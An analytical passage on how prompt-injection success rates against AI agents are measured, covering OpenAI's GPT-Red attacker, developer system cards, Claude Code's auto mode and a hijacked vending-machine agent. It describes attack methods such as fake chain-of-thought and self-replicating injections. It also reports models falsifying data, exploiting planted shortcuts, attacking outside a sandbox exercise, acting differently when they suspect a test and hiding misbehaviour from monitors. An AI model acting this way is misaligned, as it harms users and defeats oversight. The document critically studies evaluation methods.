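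The two success columns differ in the number of attempts as well as in adaptation, so the gap between them doesn't show how much adaptation alone raised the success rate. The researchers also chose whichever attack they expected to work best on each defence, and they warn against using the results to rank defences. The figures are strong evidence against the original claims of near-zero risk, but they don't estimate how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

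Surviving such a test doesn't prove that a defence is safe either. The researchers say that an evaluation should try as hard as possible to break a defence and fail.

### How GPT-Red learned to attack

OpenAI has put far more computing power into training an attacker than any of these studies did. According to its July announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company trained its attacker GPT-Red on the scale of some of its largest post-training runs, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in its browser agent, as described in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

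GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which the attacker and a varied group of defending models train at the same time. Each training environment has its own threat model, which defines what GPT-Red controls and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red might control part of a file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool.

GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a valid failure, such as a successful prompt injection. The defenders earn rewards for resisting the attack and completing their original task. Without the task requirement, a defender could earn rewards by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

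OpenAI also tested whether this training works better than just prompting a capable model. GPT-Red and a prompted GPT-5.5 tried to make a Codex coding agent leak sensitive data in ten new scenarios. GPT-Red succeeded in more of them and used fewer tokens. Each scenario accounts for ten percentage points of the success rate, so the size of GPT-Red's advantage is uncertain.

### Reading 84% against 13%

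In OpenAI's best-known result, GPT-Red and human red-teamers attacked GPT-5.1 in an internal copy of the indirect prompt injection arena that Dziemian and colleagues had described. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

The gap is hard to interpret without the number of attempts on each side, which the announcement omits. It's also unclear whether the human figure describes one person, an average or the whole group. That choice can determine whether people appear to do better or worse than the software. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an earlier paper, compared its genetic search with contest participants on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one participant succeeded in every scenario. Of the three people who tried all 29, one succeeded in 75% and the other two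 did worse than the search.

The human figure of 13% looks low for a large crowd. In the original contest, participants broke Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest attack success rate per attempt, in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). GPT-5.1 had been more vulnerable than Opus 4.5 on Gray Swan's earlier benchmark. The 13% may come from fewer people or fewer attempts than the full contest, or from a different way of counting.

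GPT-Red may also have had an advantage in using feedback. Like participants in the original contest, it could send an attack, observe the response and try again, but the participants didn't know which model they were attacking. GPT-Red had trained against a population of defenders and could break nearly every OpenAI model up to GPT-5.5, so it may have learned how GPT-5.1's close relatives tend to respond.

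Both sides in OpenAI's comparison also need to be graded under the same concealment rule, because the original contest's rule roughly halved the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Preferably, the judge would also have played no part in rewarding GPT-Red during training.

Even without the human figure, the 84% means that an attacker could break GPT-5.1 in most of these scenarios without having seen them before, if the grading is sound. To conclude that GPT-Red is a better attacker than people, we would need to know how many attempts each made.

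### Testing a model on the attacker that trained it

After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. The technical paper, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that OpenAI had used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red to train its models since GPT-5.2. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, its most robust model at the time, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

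That is an average of one success per 2,000 attempts in environments that weren't used in training. The average doesn't show how many of those environments a persistent attacker could break, and it covers only direct injections. For hostile text in web pages and developer tools, OpenAI says the model scored above 97% on several benchmarks, so failure rates there could be close to 3%.

GPT-5.6 Sol was tested in new environments, but it had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks and may have learned to recognise the techniques GPT-Red uses most. A new attacker might use techniques that GPT-Red never found, and the 0.05% doesn't measure how often those would succeed. Testing a model on a public prompt set after training on it has a similar problem, although GPT-Red can at least write new prompts.

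In OpenAI's own results, the success rate seems to depend heavily on the attack. An early version of GPT-Red discovered "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, a type of direct injection that succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that these attacks succeed less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the rate could still be many times higher than 0.05%.

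Other models have failed once the attacker changed. Meta SecAlign's failure rate rose from 2% to 96%, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from zero to 78.6% in Anthropic's computer-use test when Gray Swan supplied a stronger attacker. GPT-5.6's training was more demanding than Meta SecAlign's because GPT-Red had learned against improving defenders. GPT-5.6 may well generalise better, but only a test with a different attacker can show that. OpenAI could train a new attacker from scratch against the finished model, run search methods not used in its training, or give people the same access.

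The 0.05% figure shows that the training worked against GPT-Red, but it is best read as a measure of progress against one known attacker. OpenAI also found no loss of general ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals.

### Counting different attacks

An attacker can have a high success rate and still find only one weakness. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* notes that automated red-teamers often repeat known strategies or produce new attacks that don't work. To address this, OpenAI's paper *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used a language model to generate many different attack goals, then rewarded the attacker for attacks unlike its previous ones.

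A success rate counts every successful attack equally, but one new kind of attack can matter more than many successes of a familiar kind. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that GPT-Red found injections that agents copied into their own emails and files, much as a computer worm spreads. This happened only in simulation.

In November, Zorz (2026) reported evidence from the PIPETTE paper that repetition can weaken defences, in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. The PIPETTE paper tested two trained attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks with 7,132 successful attacks, and RL-Hammer broke 33% with 4,282.

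He and colleagues then trained copies of the model to resist each collection and tested them on 40 AgentDojo cases with three attacks that hadn't been used in training. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and with two training methods. Reinforcement learning rewards the agent for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the agent to copy the actions it took when there was no attack. The table shows the number of cases, out of 40, in which the most successful of the three attacks worked. Its last column is for PIPETTE-Red, the researchers' own attacker.

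| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only the first gap is large, and the others are only one or two cases. Zorz points out that the researchers chose these 40 cases because simple attacks had already broken them on the unprotected Qwen model, so the rates are for known weak spots. The experiment shows that a bigger collection of attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence, but it is much weaker evidence that a bigger one makes the defence worse.

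To find out whether the attackers were repeating themselves, He and colleagues needed to compare techniques instead of wording. Two payloads may share hardly any words and yet both work by claiming that the user's task is already finished. Changing the names and account numbers in a payload also makes it look new, even though the technique is the same.

Their method starts with a language model that reads each successful attack and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out the details of the task. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. An algorithm then looks for a small set of basic techniques, called a dictionary, from which it can approximately rebuild every description by combining just a few. It does this by minimising

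½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁,

where the columns of X are the descriptions, the columns of D are the basic techniques, and Γ records how much of each technique goes into each description. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalises using many techniques at once. The researchers then merge techniques that are nearly identical.

For a new attack, the algorithm picks the closest techniques in the dictionary, and a language model rates from 1 to 5 how fully they explain it. The explainability score is this rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A reworded old attack should score near 1 and a new technique near 0. Because the score measures how much of an attack is already familiar, it is more useful than a simple count when one payload combines several techniques.

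After every 25 training steps, He et al. built a new dictionary from all the attacks found so far and scored how well it explained a separate family of attacks called ChatInject. With RL-Hammer's attacks, the score on Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 0.20. With PISmith's attacks, it stagnated or drifted down after the first 50 steps. Both attackers had incentives to vary their output, but those incentives were based on wording. PIPETTE-Red, which gets an extra reward for successful attacks that its dictionary can't explain, reached about 0.60.

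The downward drift points to a weakness in the measure, because finding more attacks can lower the score even though it can't reduce the number of techniques an attacker has found. This is possibly because repeated techniques dominate the dictionary. The score also relies on language models to describe and rate the attacks, and ChatInject is only one family. An evaluator could check the groupings by having people sort a sample of attacks by technique.

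The hijacking results don't depend on this score, and they favour PIPETTE-Red in all four comparisons. However, PIPETTE-Red also found the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity. Giving each defender the same number of attacks from each collection would separate them.

The full system from He and colleagues, which adds a new way of training the defender, cut the success rate of a genetic search against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B from 92.5% to 10%. The search had up to 248 attempts per case, but it used a small attacking model and had no instructions written for this defence. In their terms, the attacker was iterative-adaptive but not defense-adaptive.

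## Developers' results and tests on live systems

Most of the attackers described so far worked in test environments. Most public success rates for attacks on agents in real products come from the developers' system cards.

### Claude Opus 5 in four tests

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on Gray Swan's benchmark, which replays attacks from a contest. Attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. If each of the benchmark's 1,130 attacks ran once, about two succeeded against Opus 5 and six against Opus 4.8 in the single-attempt tests, a difference that could be due to chance.

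Anthropic's other tests give stronger evidence of improvement. The table shows the results for Opus 5 with extended reasoning. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 200 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
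| Browser | 10 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 failed in 23 of the coding scenarios, 7 of the computer-use scenarios and 81 of the browser scenarios. The safeguards for coding and computer use are probes, which inspect text from tools for injected instructions before the model acts on it. The browser test used auto mode, which combines probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

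Attacks on coding and computer use had almost the same success rate per attempt. The attacker succeeded in a third of the coding scenarios, but all of the roughly 15 successes in computer use came from one scenario.

The choice of model and safeguards can change the rate much more. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5. With auto mode on, none succeeded against either. Probes helped less in coding, where Mythos 5's rate per attempt was 0.45% without them and 0.41% with them. The number of scenarios in which attacks succeeded rose from eight to 11 with probes, though that increase could be chance.

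The success rate still depends heavily on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported in March that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The two 200-attempt figures are multiples of one-fourteenth, so they probably come from an earlier round of the computer-use test.

Anthropic calls the threat model in its tests deliberately permissive, because the attackers practise on the test scenarios and get many attempts. It argues that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system and risk detection each time they retry. But the coding attacker practised on earlier models, so the coding rates might have been higher if it had practised on Opus 5. Anthropic has also run live bug bounties, in which outsiders attack its newest model directly. It was still setting up the one for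 Opus 5 when it published the card.

### Comparing one developer with another

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, gives an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. This figure is not directly comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5, because OpenAI used a larger set of 1,810 attacks, including some from an April contest. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, appears in both companies' cards, with a rate within 15 attempts of 20.0% in Anthropic's and 27.0% in OpenAI's.

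The two developers also tested under different safeguards. Anthropic tested Claude models without additional safeguards and tested competitors through their public services, which may include safeguards. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. Astra probably looks worse because of the larger attack set and better because of the safeguards, so readers can't tell from the two cards how far apart the models are.

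Different tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. Sol is the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the three models' average success rates on OpenAI's own indirect prompt injections, and Anthropic's card gives their rates on Gray Swan's benchmark.

| Model | OpenAI's test, per attempt | Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 attempts |
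| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Luna does best on OpenAI's test and worst on Gray Swan's. The different units may explain part of this, since failures spread thinly over many scenarios add up over 15 attempts. The source of the attacks may also matter. GPT-5.6 was trained on attacks from GPT-Red, which OpenAI's test also uses, and the less capable models may have learned to resist those attacks better than the human-written ones in Gray Swan's set. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages don't give the probability of a breach in a real product.

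On the same internal test, Astra's failure rate was 0.21%, about one eighteenth of Sol's. On Gray Swan's benchmark it was about a third of Sol's. Both results point to a real improvement, but its size differs greatly between the two tests.

Developers also differ in what they leave out. VentureBeat noted that Anthropic had published success rates by setting, number of attempts and safeguards, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores but no separate success rates for each setting. For Gray Swan's benchmark, the Astra card combines coding, tool use and computer use into one rate and doesn't show how Astra performs with its safeguards off. A company planning to build its own agent on the model therefore can't tell how much of the protection comes from the model itself.

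Newer models have already followed both. The September commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that the two models resist indirect prompt injection better than their predecessors. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November.

### What a zero means

The Decoder reported the browser result with auto mode under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, attackers could still break up to 2.3% of similar scenarios within ten attempts, according to the rule of three. Anthropic describes the test as adaptive but doesn't say whether the red-teamers could revise their attacks after auto mode blocked them.

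A second result of zero comes from a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code used to ask the user to approve many of its actions. In auto mode, a classifier instead checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the test, which the company commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, before making auto mode the default in August.

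Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios with indirect prompt injections and kept them secret from Anthropic. It optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, then ran each scenario ten times on newer ones. None of the 720 attempts against Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded, and the results for Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 were the same.

With no successes in 720 runs, the 95% upper limit on the success rate depends on how similar the ten runs of each scenario are. If all 720 runs are independent, the limit is 3/720, or about 0.4%. If the ten runs of a scenario always give the same result, the test contains only 72 independent observations, and the limit is about 4%. The right figure lies between these two. Including the results for the other two models adds little information, because they faced the same 72 scenarios.

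Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test, so they don't cover an attacker who practises on Opus 5 in auto mode or a kind of attack that Trajectory Labs didn't include.

The zero result is also weak evidence that auto mode works. Without auto mode or any other additional safeguard, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time. If that average covers the same three models, it means two successes in 2,160 attempts. Assuming independent runs, all three models would then score zero about one time in seven even if auto mode did nothing. The browser test is much stronger evidence for auto mode, because almost 400 attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 without it and none succeeded with it.

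Trajectory Labs also tested GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% when a second model reviewed risky commands. The attacks were tuned on a Claude model, which should have made them more dangerous to other Claude models than to GPT-5.6, so the tuning doesn't explain why Codex did worse than the Claude models. But OpenAI had released a new version of the reviewing model by the time Anthropic published the results. Trajectory Labs also built the browser connection that both agents used, and it lacked the safeguards in either company's own browser extension.

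Two other tests in Anthropic's article measure how often the classifier misses a harmful action. In the first, 1,053 paid testers each saw a dangerous command among the requests they were asked to approve or reject. They caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode caught 89% of the same commands. In the second, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

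The classifier can miss 11% or 7% of attacks and the full test can still record no successes, because a prompt injection usually has to fool the model before the classifier has anything to block. If attacks fool the model in 0.09% of attempts and the classifier misses about a tenth of those, roughly one attempt in 10,000 would succeed. This estimate assumes that attacks that fool the model are no more likely than others to get past the classifier. An attacker trying to beat both would look for attacks that violate this assumption.

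Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, welcomed the results but asked for more independent confirmation. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger tried a new attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that it worked in three of five runs in each of two configurations and in four of five in another. The exact 95% confidence interval is 15% to 95% for three successes in five runs, and 28% to 99% for four. Rehberger warned that these small samples don't give a general success rate.

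Even the lowest of these limits is far above 4%. This doesn't contradict the earlier test, because this attack was a different kind. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, agreed with a reader that it wasn't a classic prompt injection, since the model never followed malicious instructions. The 72 scenarios therefore didn't represent this kind of attack, and running them more times wouldn't have revealed it.

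Anthropic closed Rehberger's report without treating it as a vulnerability. According to Crosley, the company replied that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. It said the real protection comes from isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and restricting its network access. Anthropic's August article had already said that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and recommended that users review high-stakes changes themselves.

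Rehberger thought this reply was hard to reconcile with how Anthropic had publicised the figure of zero. Crosley considers the reply honest but argues that Anthropic should never have marketed the figure as a property of the product. Crosley's argument seems right to us, because the figure describes how three models handled 72 scenarios, and many users would have taken it to apply to attacks in general.

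### A simulated vending machine and a real one

In the auto mode case, a test with reassuring results missed a weakness in the product. In OpenAI's vending machine experiment, by contrast, a weakness found in simulation was also present in a live system. The company Andon Labs had built an AI agent to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent set prices, ordered stock and handled customers' orders.

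According to *GPT-Red*, OpenAI gave its trained attacker a description of the system and access to a simulated agent that closely resembled the real one. GPT-Red could send attacks to the simulated agent and see which tools it called in response. After refining its attacks there, GPT-Red attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals:

- It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest price allowed.
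- It got the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50.
- It got the agent to cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI reported the vulnerabilities, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results in July.

Three goals on one machine are too few for a useful success rate, especially since one weakness could explain all three results. The announcement also doesn't say how many attempts GPT-Red made, either in the simulation or on the live machine. But the experiment shows that these attacks were possible on a system in use, and that practice on a copy can be enough to prepare them.

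The owner of the vending machine would have seen only GPT-Red's finished attacks, however many had failed in the simulation first. This weakens the argument that real attackers can't retry without being noticed. It also makes a limit on attempts against the live system a poor measure of an attacker's total effort. Many outsiders would lack the close simulation and the description of the system that GPT-Red had. But if anyone can install a product, as with Claude Code, attackers can practise on their own copy.

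### Whether models act differently in tests

A simulation can also mislead evaluators if the model recognises it. If a model identified half the scenarios as tests and resisted every attack in those, a true success rate of 10% would appear as 5%.

Most of the evidence comes from tests of whether models misbehave without an attacker. Evaluators read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and count how often it mentions that it may be in a test. Apollo Research found such mentions in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's. At the highest setting, the figure for GPT-6 Astra was 50.6%. According to OpenAI's card, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor.

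In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, considers Astra's low rates weak evidence either way because the model so often recognised that it was being evaluated.

A similar dispute concerns one of OpenAI's own tests. The company gave models very hard cybersecurity problems and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding software. Sol tried to exploit the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the situation is contrived and that in at least half of the runs Astra reasoned about how it would be graded.

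OpenAI reports that most of this reasoning was about whether the problem was deliberately impossible, which isn't the same as spotting the planted shortcut. It looks separately for cases in which reasoning about oversight seems to have shaped the model's behaviour. This is more useful than counting every mention of a test, but it relies on another model to interpret the chain of thought and can't show that the reasoning caused the behaviour. OpenAI says that a zero on this test doesn't show that Astra would stay within every boundary in real use.

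A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra took harmful actions outside the exercise, such as trying to get malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in it. The institute doesn't yet know whether Astra attacked because it thought the targets were fake.

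A model's output also doesn't show everything it notices. Claude Opus 5 was less likely than three other recent Claude models to mention that it suspected a test, and Anthropic doesn't know why. But when researchers examined the model's internal activity, they found signs that it sometimes took a grader into account without mentioning one. In one case this happened during ordinary work inside Anthropic, where nobody was grading it, so models can also mistake real use for a test.

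Another approach is to ask models directly to distinguish evaluation data from deployment data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 66% to 68% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 76% to 80%, according to the notes in *Claude Sonnet 4.6*. These results show that models can detect differences between the two kinds of data when asked, but not that they do so unprompted or act on the distinction.

To estimate how much an attack's success rate changes when the model recognizes a test, evaluators could run the same attack in two versions of a scenario, one with obvious signs of a test and one without, and compare the success rates. Sorting existing runs by whether the model mentioned a test is easier but less reliable, because the scenarios that look most artificial may also be the easiest or hardest to attack.

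### Tests built from real usage

Evaluators can remove many signs of a test by starting from real tasks that people have given an agent. OpenAI did this for Astra in what it calls a deployment simulation. It selected 54,218 tasks that its employees had given Codex and for which it could recover the conversation and files. It kept each conversation fixed up to the last turn, then had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new last turn. A language model simulated the agent's tools and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the files.

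A monitor then graded each new turn for misaligned behaviour. It flagged serious cases, such as deleting stored data without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). Astra therefore had 53% fewer flagged runs, but with so few cases the plausible range is roughly 30% to 69% fewer, assuming the two sets of runs are independent.

The monitor based its verdicts on the models' chains of thought, and OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. If the monitor missed more of Astra's serious cases for this reason, the true difference between the models would be smaller than 53%. A larger sample wouldn't correct this error, because it would come from the monitor having a different true positive rate for each model.

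In one of two tests of its simulation's realism, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of records, one original and one with Astra's new turn, and asked it to pick the original. Sol picked the simulated record 42.6% of the time. If the simulation were perfect, Sol would pick it about 50% of the time, so Sol did only slightly better than chance.

The other measure was how often the model's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation. This happened in 9.6% of Astra's simulated runs, 2.8% of Sol's and 0.76% of the original work. Because several models had produced the original work, part of the gap between it and Astra's runs could reflect Astra's general tendency to suspect tests rather than recognition of the simulation. OpenAI therefore trusts the paired comparison more. When it dropped the tasks on which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

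The simulation has no attacker, so it doesn't produce an attack success rate. Its tasks come from OpenAI's own staff, and the company warns that outside users' work may differ. Apollo's test of auto mode came closer to an attack test because it inserted harmful material into records of real coding work, but it measured only whether the classifier would block that material. Evaluators could combine the two methods by hiding payloads in the emails, files and web pages of past tasks, then letting the model continue from there. They would need the users' permission or a way to remove private information, and a person would have to check that each payload arrived by a route a real attacker could use.

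OpenAI's Production Benchmarks consist of conversations modelled on difficult cases from real use, which the company chose because its existing models handled them badly. The error rates therefore don't estimate how often the model fails in ordinary conversations.

Anthropic compared real Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages aren't rates for all sessions, because they cover only flagged sessions from users who had agreed to share their data. Users also chose the mode themselves, and those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. Assigning the mode at random would remove that difference, but it would give some users a setting that Anthropic believes is less safe.
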